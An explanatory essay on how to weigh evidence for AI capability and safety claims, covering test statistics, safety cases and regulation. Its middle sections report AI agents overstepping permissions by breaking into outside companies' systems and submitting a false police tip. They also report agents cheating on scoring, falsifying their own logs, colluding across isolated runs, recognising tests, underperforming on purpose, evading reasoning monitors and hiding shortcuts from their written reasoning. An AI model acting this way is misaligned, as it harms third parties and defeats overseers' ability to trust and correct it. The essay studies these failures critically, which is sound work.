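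METR has skilled people do tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they need. Models then attempt the same tasks. Their success rate falls as the tasks get longer, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and METR estimated that the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months.

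A horizon of 27 hours means that a model succeeds at about half of the tasks that would take a person 27 hours, so an employer can't count on it to complete any particular one. The model itself may finish such a task in one hour. Suppose, for illustration, that the odds of success equal the horizon divided by the time a person would need, so that a 27-hour task has even odds. An 80 per cent chance of success requires odds of 4 to 1, which limits the task to 6¾ hours of a person's time. The limit is 3 hours for a 90 per cent chance and about 16 minutes for 99 per cent. The real curve may be steeper or flatter, but someone who needs reliability should always expect a much shorter horizon than the headline figure.

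Growth from 1 hour to 27 hours in 20 months is an average doubling time of 4.2 months, slightly longer than METR's 3.6. The difference may be because progress sped up or because the change to harder tasks lowered the later figure. Either way, growth is very fast and would remain so after any plausible correction.

METR's title mentions the growing difficulty of measurement, which is partly due to expense. At $100 an hour, one person's attempt at a 27-hour task costs $2,700, and a reliable curve requires many tasks, each attempted by several people. Models also usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimization tasks, which leaves fewer tasks for distinguishing a very good model from a better one.

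### Work that is hard to score

The other difficulty is that a computer can grade only some kinds of work. In 2025 METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from large open-source projects. The model's code passed the projects' own tests 38 per cent of the time, but when METR's reviewers read it, they found that none of it was usable as it stood. The problems included missing documentation, code that was hard to read, and too few new tests. The automatic tests checked whether the code ran, but not these other qualities that matter to the people who maintain a project.

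FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, tries to measure whether a project's maintainer would merge an AI-written change, that is, accept it into the official code. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reports a score of 49.1 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison. The tasks and models differ from METR's, so one result can't be meaningfully subtracted from the other, but a model whose work maintainers would accept about half the time is much more useful than one whose work needed repair every time.

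Cognition sells an AI programmer, and the comparison comes from the company whose model finished first. These commercial interests don't make the score wrong, but they matter more than they would for a proof, because "would merge" is a judgement, and a judgement can be biased without anyone noticing.

Grading errors also limit what the scores can show. Suppose graders get 10 per cent of their decisions wrong in each direction. The errors nearly cancel when about half the changes deserve merging, so a score of 49.1 would be about right. But a model whose every change deserved merging would score only 90, and one that deserved 95 would score 86. As models improve, their scores bunch within a few points of each other, and differences between graders become easier to mistake for differences between models.

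A stricter version of the test would borrow from the trial that nobody ran on AD-X2. Maintainers would receive a mix of changes written by AI and by experienced programmers, all unlabelled and in the same format. The merge rate for the human changes would show what a competent person scores, which the 49.1 per cent figure alone does not show. Six months later, the testers could count how many merged changes had to be undone.

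## Evidence for claims that an AI system is safe

A safety claim states that an AI system cannot or will not cause a specified harm in a specified use. It is harder to establish than a capability claim. If Claude produces one correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis with a mathematician guiding it, that shows it can do so, however often it failed before. But no finite number of tests without a failure can prove that a harm will never happen, and one failure can disprove the safety claim.

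A test cannot prove that a machine will run forever. Even if nobody was cranking Orffyreus's wheel at Kassel, and it turned by itself for all 53 days of the sealed-room test, making about two million turns, it could still have stopped on the 54th day. Most AI developers make the weaker claim that a harm will be rare, which enough tests can support.

### The rule of three

If n independent trials produce no failures, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. When each trial has a probability p of failing, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. If the failure rate were higher than that, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials would be less than 5 per cent.

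After 300 clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, which would mean 10,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take three million clean tests. A single failure in n tests raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so getting back to the original figure takes nearly 60 per cent more tests. For the Kassel wheel, 53 days without a stop would rule out only an average running time between stops of less than about 18 days.

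The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that they are a random sample of real use, that the tester notices every failure and that the system does not change afterwards. AI tests can break all of these assumptions:

- **Independence.** Suppose the 300 tests are really 30 questions, each worded in ten ways. If the model treats all ten wordings alike, the tester has run only 30 trials, and the limit rises to 10 per cent.
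- **Random sampling.** Some users look for failures. If each attempt to get a forbidden answer has a 1 per cent chance of working, someone who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.
- **Detection.** If the grader notices only half of the failures, the limit doubles to 2 per cent.
- **No changes.** Developers often update their models and connect them to new tools, and the old tests may not apply to the new system.

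In September 2026 OpenAI reported results for its model GPT-6 Astra on a test the company had built to see whether a model with a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to attack. GPT-6 Astra did so in 0 per cent of cases, compared with 48 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, when that model ran without its usual safeguards.

It takes far less evidence to show that one model is safer than another than to show that either is safe. Passing 20 trials without a failure would be enough to show that Astra had a lower failure rate than Sol, because a model with Sol's failure rate would have only about two chances in a million of doing so. But that result would still be consistent with a failure rate of about 15 per cent.

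Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the model, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It also clarified which tests it had built after training the model. A model trained on situations like those in a test may pass the test and still behave badly elsewhere.

### When a low score is misleading

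Some safety claims depend on a model's inability to do something dangerous, such as helping a novice make a weapon. Weak elicitation can make such a claim look true. Testers might ask each question once and give the model no tools, while a determined user tries for weeks with better software. The claim can also become false without any change to the model if somebody builds a better system around it, as Meyerson's team did with voting.

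Refusals make low scores harder to interpret, because a model that refuses a question may still know the answer. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra for dangerous knowledge, it counted refusals as successes to get a cautious upper estimate. If a model answers 60 of 200 questions correctly, gets 60 wrong and refuses the other 80, its true score could be anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent, and someone assessing the danger should use the higher figure.

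This method does not catch a model that gives wrong answers on purpose. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers deliberate underperformance together with evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that can tell a test from real use could behave well only in the test.

Models have recognized tests for some time. *'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognized tests and told researchers it would prefer them to be honest about what was happening. A year later, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast. The system card for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports more such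 signs. The new model was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

A model that recognizes a test does not necessarily behave differently in it. If testers could identify every trial in which the model recognized the test, they could discard those trials. If 1,000 trials produced no failures, discarding 411 of them would raise the upper limit on the failure rate only from 0.3 to 0.5 per cent. But a model can recognize a test without writing that it has, and testers then do not know which trials to discard.

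### Training that hides the evidence

Developers often read a model's written reasoning to find out why it did something, but training can make this evidence less reliable. In October 2026 Google described a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model could avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by leaving them out of its reasoning.

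*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results from Google's report. Words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent, but features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end. It would have mentioned 89 of the first and 80 of the second. Someone who counted only the shortcuts it mentioned would think that shortcuts had fallen by about 10 per cent, when they had risen by 26 per cent.

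In a comparable run where Google had hidden the model's thoughts, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change. The affected run was small and not part of any production model, so the percentages may not apply to Gemini 4. But they show that a developer needs to check what a model did as well as what it wrote, and to report whether training put any pressure on the writing.

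### A safety case step by step

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Unlike a list of test scores, it has to explain why the evidence should reassure readers, which gives critics specific reasoning to challenge. Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, published in October 2025, is an early example for AI.

Anthropic (2025) claims that its frontier models from summer 2025 did not pose a significant risk of autonomous actions that would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The claim doesn't cover deliberate misuse by people, or lesser faults such as flattering users or writing code that only appears to pass a test. The report is therefore not evidence that the models were safe in general, just as a Lean proof of one theorem in a paper does not verify the others.

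Anthropic's argument relied mainly on its moderate confidence that the models had no consistent dangerous goals and that they could not reliably carry out complicated sabotage undetected. It did not think these points were enough on their own, so it also examined the most likely routes to a catastrophe one by one.

The report's evidence includes tests in which an automated auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour, an evaluation by Apollo Research, and a small test for pro-AI bias in handling news. The argument from this evidence assumes that the models behave in tests as they do in use and that their written reasoning reveals enough of what they are doing.

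A model with dangerous goals might recognize the tests and hide those goals. The second part of the argument addresses this, because a model that is bad at deception could not keep hiding them. But the two parts are not independent, since a model clever enough to fool the tests is also more likely to be able to hide sabotage. Suppose each part has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If they were independent, both would be wrong 1 per cent of the time. If the second part fails half the time when the first does, the figure rises to 5 per cent. The second part also becomes weaker as models become more capable.

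METR reviewed the report and agreed with its overall conclusion, but had reservations about some of the arguments and evidence. Those reservations make the review more useful than a simple endorsement, because Anthropic can see which parts to improve. But reviewers can only judge the evidence that somebody has found.

A later report was missing relevant evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic published an assessment covering Claude Opus 4.6 that rated the risk of sabotage as low but not negligible, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). An early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into real companies' systems during a test in January, but Anthropic did not discover this until August, so the assessment could not take it into account. That version was unfinished, and the break-in was not the kind of catastrophe the report was about, but it was still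 relevant evidence about what the model might do without permission.

### Proofs of safety

Some researchers want to replace this kind of judgement with mathematical proof, which Rice's theorem does not rule out for a particular system. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues (2024), proposes an approach with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification.

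For example, if a system controls the valves of a chemical tank, the world model would consist of equations for how pressure responds to heat and flow, and the specification might be that pressure never exceeds 10 atmospheres. The proof would cover every sequence of valve settings the system could choose, including untested ones, so the rule of three would not apply.

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that a formal proof of safety concerns symbols and not the physical world. If the equations for a tank leave out a corroded pipe, the proof remains valid but the tank can still burst. Evidence that the proof's model of the world is accurate has to come from observation, which has the same limits as testing. Suppose a proof shows that the chance of an accident is one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the model omits something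 that could cause one. Adding the two risks gives an upper bound on the accident risk of slightly more than one in 1,000.

Supporters can reply that the model can allow for a wide range of possibilities, such as any pipe leaking at any time, instead of predicting exactly what will happen. The proof can then cover the worst of those possibilities. Engineers can also inspect an explicit list of assumptions more easily than the billions of numbers inside a neural network. This makes the approach promising for a chemical tank or another narrow system where engineers understand the physics. It is much less promising for an assistant that talks to millions of people, because nobody has a reliable mathematical model of how people will respond to what it writes.

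### The Hugging Face break-in

A break-in in July 2026 showed how a wrong assumption about a system's surroundings can make a safety measure fail. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, on cybersecurity exercises. The company intended to keep them completely isolated from one another.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents discovered a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. Many had been given tasks that, by mistake, were impossible to complete as intended, and were looking for a way to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the exercise's automatic scoring worked.

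The agents communicated through a shared internal service that, as METR understood it, nobody had specifically designed to isolate its users. A formal proof that the agents were isolated would have been worthless if its world model omitted that service.

The break-in also shows why the rule of three can badly underestimate a risk. The rule treats each agent as a separate trial, but these agents learned from one another. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 had joined the discussion. If one agent in 1,000 would find such a channel by itself, testing agents one at a time would predict one or two incidents among about 1,200 agents. But when agents can share what they find, one discovery can involve hundreds of them.

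METR's investigation was more independent than most tests of AI systems, although OpenAI still had considerable control. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. METR noted that the first set of records was incomplete, and OpenAI then invited the team back and supplied more. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published report, but METR stated that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where noted.

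The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, all extremely long, and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also tried to falsify their own records, and had succeeded in parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated. The falsifications METR found were small, but a safety test that relies on a system's own logs still needs a second copy that the system cannot alter.

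METR also admitted that it had considered how its report might affect other companies' willingness to invite investigators. This influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, although METR stands by its substantive conclusions. Any investigator that needs a company's permission to enter faces this pressure, just as the Bureau of Standards faced pressure from the minister who controlled its budget.

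### Anthropic's disclosures

After searching its own records, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 three similar incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It later found the January incident with Opus 4.6. The models had been told in the test instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

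Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation and wrote that it should not have relied solely on what Claude said it believed. Investigators had shown individual pieces of evidence from one incident to fresh copies of the same model, Claude Mythos 5, and the copies were much more likely to recognize that the systems were real. When the investigators reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged the possible harm more often but generally carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

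These experiments are a good way to test a model's explanation of its own behavior. They also showed that one apparently reassuring result was partly luck. In another of the incidents, an internal research model had stopped its attack as soon as it identified its target as real, but when the investigators reran that incident, the model continued the attack in most cases.

The usual worry about evaluation awareness is that a model will behave better in a test than in real use. Here the models treated the real world as a test and behaved worse than they might have otherwise. More realistic tests alone cannot solve this problem, because a model that has seen many of them may also become more likely to treat real situations as tests.

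How often the incidents occur depends heavily on what one counts. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious as these four, a rate of about one in 120 million. But in most of those transcripts, the model was not in a similar situation. When Anthropic recreated the conditions of the Mythos 5 incident, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took such actions about 30 per cent of the time. They always wrote first that they were in a simulation, which was true this time, so Anthropic is cautious about what the figures mean for real use.

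Anthropic's pre-release checks had not shown that its models could misbehave this severely. It had never tested them on a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated. It has now added such tests, but says that building tests that represent how a model behaves in real use is an open research problem. It has also agreed to let METR investigate the incidents, with wide access to staff and transcripts.

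Monitoring would have helped in some of these cases. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch such behaviour. But a separate monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. A second safeguard adds little protection if the same false explanation can defeat both.

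In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases. Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website, exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions on access to data and on its own web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic called most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude could not complete its task, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

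One case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had told to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police through a website. The tip did little damage because the website marked it as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of it 81 days later, from Anthropic.

Anthropic said that the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact". That is a fair description of the harm, but the harm was limited partly by a spam filter. A safety record that counted only harm would have left out the false tip. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This makes the tests safer, but also less like the conditions in which customers use Claude.

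### Waymo's 270 million miles

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has much better evidence of safety than any chatbot developer. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which found that its cars were in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

This claim is easier to test than a claim that something never happens, because it concerns a rate. The data also come from real roads, so the cars cannot behave well for a test and differently for customers. An injury crash is a fairly clear event, and people usually notice it. If human drivers would have had 1,000 such crashes over the same distance, Waymo's cars would have had 180. Chance would normally shift that number by fewer than 30 either way, so it cannot explain the difference.

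The choice of comparison group could explain some of the difference between the crash rates of Waymo's taxis and human drivers. A taxi that drives slowly through a city should be compared with people driving on the same kinds of street, because the average for all American roads includes rural highways. People also fail to report some minor crashes, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. Waymo produced the analysis itself, so outsiders need enough of its data to repeat the comparison with different assumptions.

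Even 270 million miles are too few to settle how death rates compare, because deaths are much rarer than injuries. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that driverless cars would need to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their death rate was no higher than that of American drivers, about 1.09 per 100 million miles. This is the rule of three again, since 3 divided by 275 million is 1.09 per 100 million. Waymo has driven about that far, so even a record with no deaths would only just show that its cars' death rate was no higher than average.

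An average can also hide a situation that the cars handle badly. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, so these events would not have changed its injury figures. The company paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept providing more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

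By the end of the month Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. When a person misreads a road closure, the error is limited to one driver, but Waymo's cars share their software, so a fault in one can appear in all of them at once.

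## Who should bear the burden of proof for AI claims

Most people who make claims about AI have far less evidence than Waymo, which can count its crashes, but somebody still has to decide what to do before better evidence is available. The burden of proof determines who loses if nobody ever produces good evidence. American patent law has one rule for shifting the burden from the examiner to the applicant, but no single rule would suit AI, because a wrong decision about an advertisement usually does much less harm than a wrong decision about a weapon.

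### Four kinds of claim

Sellers boast about AI systems to attract customers and investors. Researchers publish scientific results for others to check and build on. Critics, and sometimes developers, warn that a system could cause serious harm, while developers give assurances that it will not. People often judge all four kinds of claim by the same rule, although the consequences of error differ.

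| Claim | If people believe it and it is false | If people doubt it and it is true | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's boast | Customers waste money and honest rivals lose sales | A good product sells slowly until its maker tests it | The seller |
| Scientific result | Researchers build on a mistake | Useful work starts late | The authors, until they publish everything |
| Warning of danger | Needless rules delay useful products | People suffer a harm they could have prevented | Mostly the developer |
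| Assurance of safety | People suffer a harm they did not prepare for | A useful system stays off the market | The developer |

The last column matters because demanding evidence from someone who cannot get it is pointless. A company can easily test its own product, and a scientist can publish the data. An outsider who thinks a model is dangerous usually cannot see its training records, incident logs or unreleased versions.

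Warnings and assurances are often about the same fact, such as whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Before anyone has good evidence, neither side can prove its case, so the model goes on sale if critics bear the burden of proof and stays in the laboratory if the developer does.

Some developers have partly accepted this burden. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing on the international report of the same name, reports that major developers tested new models in 2025 and could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The developers released the models with stronger safeguards, treating the lack of proof of safety as a reason for precautions but not for withholding the models.

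One statement can also be more than one kind of claim. A company that advertises its model as better than any human expert at finding software flaws has also given regulators a reason to worry about hacking. It should not be able to tell regulators that the ability is speculative while advertising it to customers as proven.

How much evidence a warning needs depends on the proposed response. Suppose an accident would cost €10 billion. A reporting rule that costs €5 million and halves the chance of the accident is worthwhile if that chance is above 0.1 per cent. A ban that removes the risk but costs €2 billion in lost benefits is worthwhile only if the chance is above 20 per cent. A warning with a 2 per cent chance of being right would therefore justify the reporting rule but not the ban.

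### The case for making critics prove the danger

Some people put the burden on whoever predicts dramatic capabilities or dangers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) disagrees with this position but quotes several people who hold it. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants governments to keep their existing rules until they understand how much risk AI adds to that of existing computer systems. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill meant to prevent future catastrophes, and wrote that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their book *AI Snake Oil* that estimating the probability of disaster from human-level AI is not meaningful because "we have no past data to calibrate our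 predictions".

A good reason for this position is that warnings are easy to make. Laplace's objection to extravagant promises also applies to predictions of disaster, because anyone can imagine a bigger catastrophe without finding new evidence.

The position works badly when harm happens before there is evidence of it. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which completed nine successful flights before it exploded on its tenth launch in 1986. Those successes contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings, even though nine successes are consistent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate as high as 28 per cent.

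Developers can also keep the evidence to themselves. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but, according to Casper and colleagues, never published a report on their causes. Nobody was in danger, because the chatbot could only write, but researchers lost a chance to learn how Microsoft's decisions had led to the threats.

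### The case for making developers prove safety

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues took the opposite position in *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024). They argued that developers of the most advanced systems should have to show that their plans keep the risks within acceptable limits. They pointed to aviation and medical devices, where companies make this argument in a safety case.

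Requiring developers to show that a system is safe before release puts the burden on the people who have the records and profit from the release. It gives them a reason to pay for safety research, because better evidence would get their product to market sooner. But testing cannot rule out harm entirely, so the rule would block every system unless a regulator first set an acceptable level of risk.

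Some evidence is also impossible to collect before release. If a regulator demanded proof that driverless cars were no deadlier than human drivers before allowing them on public roads, it would never get that proof.

### Policies that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues propose a way out of this stalemate. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that limited evidence can justify postponing a ban, but they see it as a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing information.

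They list 15 such measures, including registering advanced models with the government, reporting incidents, having outsiders assess the risks and protecting whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had at least partly adopted 14, while the United Kingdom and the United States had each fully adopted only one, creating a government institute to study AI.

Most of the measures require developers to keep written records. Lawyers often advise companies not to record possible defects, since an opponent could use the records in court. Without a legal duty to document risks, a company that investigates carefully can end up worse off than one that doesn't.

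Incident reporting can create the same problem if it covers only incidents a company already knows about. Anthropic found its models' break-ins by searching its own records, and a company that never searched would have had less to report. A useful rule would require developers to search for incidents as well as report them.

Casper and colleagues answer the complaint that their measures would burden developers by noting that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to carry out some of the most demanding ones, such as risk assessments. This answer is weaker for smaller companies, which have made no such promises and have fewer staff to do the work. It would make sense to apply the most demanding duties only to the largest developers.

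The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments that act early may adopt useless measures, but waiting may leave people unprotected. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated someone to its advisory panel. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, so governments can agree on its summary of the evidence without agreeing on who should bear the burden of proof.

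### Where the positions really differ

Both sides want evidence, and they agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before adopting "highly committal policy". Casper and colleagues criticize that article, but acknowledge that it also called for a registry, evaluations and incident reporting. Many people who want strong evidence before a ban also want governments to encourage testing before release and to protect outside researchers from legal threats.

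When a serious danger has no precedent, Narayanan and Kapoor would not base policy on speculative estimates of its probability. Casper and colleagues answer that people predicted damage to the ozone layer before anyone had detected it, and that this prediction led scientists to look for it.

They also disagree about motives. Tobacco companies spent years calling for more research to delay regulation, and Casper and colleagues suspect that some AI companies are doing the same. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to see a demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay". His experience is a good reason to ask who benefits from waiting, but some calls for more evidence are honest, and someone with a bad motive can still give a true warning.

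Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, combine parts of both positions. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organizations change. They also take seriously the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research, and plan to test claims about it regularly to get early warning.

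In the first tests by Kapoor and colleagues, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. The researchers see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis ten days later fits this view, because a computer could check it. These results apply only to the agents tested, so the researchers intend to repeat the tests with newer ones.

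Their main answer to danger is resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand harm. This avoids much of the argument about who bears the burden of proof. For example, fixing the security flaws in a hospital's computers is worthwhile whether the next attacker is an AI agent or a person, so nobody has to prove a prediction about AI first. Resilience offers less protection against harms that nobody has thought of or that are too large to absorb.

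### Evidence before advertising

American law already requires advertisers to have evidence for a factual claim before they make it, a rule known as prior substantiation. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the rule, decides how much evidence an advertiser needs partly by weighing the consequences of a false claim, the benefits of a true one and the cost of testing.

Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98 per cent accurate, but independent testing found that it was right only 53 per cent of the time on general content, the National Law Review reports. According to the FTC's complaint, Workado claimed it had developed the tool using blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the model could effectively classify only academic writing.

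The difference would matter a great deal to a teacher deciding whether to punish a student. Suppose she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the student used AI, and the tool is equally accurate on human and AI writing. If the tool is 98 per cent accurate, a positive result raises that chance to about 84 per cent. If it is 53 per cent accurate, the chance rises only to about 11 per cent.

Workado could have found the problem in an afternoon by testing its tool on 20 blog posts of known origin. A tool that is 98 per cent accurate has a 99 per cent chance of classifying at least 18 of the 20 correctly, while one that is 53 per cent accurate has only about one chance in 2,000.

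In August 2025 the FTC voted 3–0 to approve a final order barring Workado from making claims about how well its detection products work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes them. Workado must keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and file compliance reports for four years. The FTC did not have to prove that Workado meant to deceive anyone. In the AD-X2 case, the Post Office said it could not prove that the seller had meant to deceive.

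When the FTC proposed the order, an official said that misleading claims also hurt legitimate providers of AI products by making it harder for them to reach customers. A company that tests its detector and advertises the 80 per cent accuracy it measured will lose sales to one that invents a figure of 98 per cent.

In a note to clients, *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), the law firm Crowell & Moring predicted that the FTC would keep scrutinizing such claims under the new administration, but said the standard for "competent and reliable evidence" about AI was still developing. That leaves room for argument about harder cases than Workado's, such as a chatbot sold as "as good as a lawyer", because people first have to agree on which legal work to test.

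### Developers' duties in Europe and California

The European Union's AI Act shifts part of the burden to developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks. If a developer uses more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model, the law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, roughly a risk of large-scale harm. Unless the developer successfully argues that its model is an exception, it must evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

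The amount of computation used to train a model is a crude measure of its danger, since a small model trained on biological data could be more dangerous than a large one trained on novels. Casper and colleagues defend computation thresholds for process rules because the developer of a harmless model that exceeds the threshold only has to do some unnecessary paperwork. They would want a more careful cost-benefit analysis before a government used a threshold to keep models off the market.

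The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission can evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to evaluate models matters at least as much as the fines, because the Commission no longer has to rely only on evidence developers choose to provide.

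On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after both companies disclosed that their agents had broken out of tests and hacked other organizations. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the law would not apply to a model until it was on sale, so it would not cover the break-in at Hugging Face during testing.

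California's SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, mainly sets process rules. Large developers of advanced models must publish their plans for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, and must also publish a report on each new model. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days of discovering them. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

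SB 1047 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing a catastrophe. SB 53 lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable, but requires them to publish their decision. This gives outsiders something to criticize and makes it harder for a company to quietly lower its standards. Publication does not help much if the company publishes a weak plan and then follows it.

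### Utah's staged permission

Utah has tried collecting evidence that only real use can supply. In October 2026 Nolla Health, a New York company, began a state-approved pilot in which its AI system writes first prescriptions for topical acne treatments. Sunil (2026) explains in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* that patients send photographs of their faces and their medical history, and the app calculates a severity score. The app refers severe or complex cases to a doctor.

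*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes how Nolla's system gains independence in stages. A doctor must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, the system issues prescriptions itself and doctors review them afterwards. After that, doctors check a weekly sample.

By the rule of three, if there are no serious mistakes in 100 patients, the rate of such mistakes is probably below 3 per cent. With none in 500, the limit falls to 0.6 per cent. That may be acceptable for a cream that can irritate the skin, but it would be far too high for a drug that can kill.

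The weekly samples are a weaker check. Suppose the system makes a serious mistake with one patient in 100, and a doctor reviews 20 prescriptions a week. Each sample has about an 18 per cent chance of including a mistake, so finding the first one would take five or six weeks on average. A doctor who sees the system's choice first may also approve something she would not have prescribed herself, so it would be better to have some doctors decide before they see it.

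The contract gives Nolla other reasons to be careful. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts 12 months and forbids Nolla from using its terms of service to limit its legal liability for harm. Nolla also may not advertise in a way that implies the state's endorsement, so it cannot easily use the pilot the way Aquella's promoters used their Bureau of Standards report.

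An earlier Utah pilot began in January and lets an AI system from Doctronic renew prescriptions. *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, notes that doctors review the first 250 patients' renewals as they happen and the next 1,000 afterwards. These numbers are larger than Nolla's, but Bruce reports that the pilot covers nearly 200 medications. That averages about six reviewed patients per drug, so a problem with one drug could easily go unnoticed.

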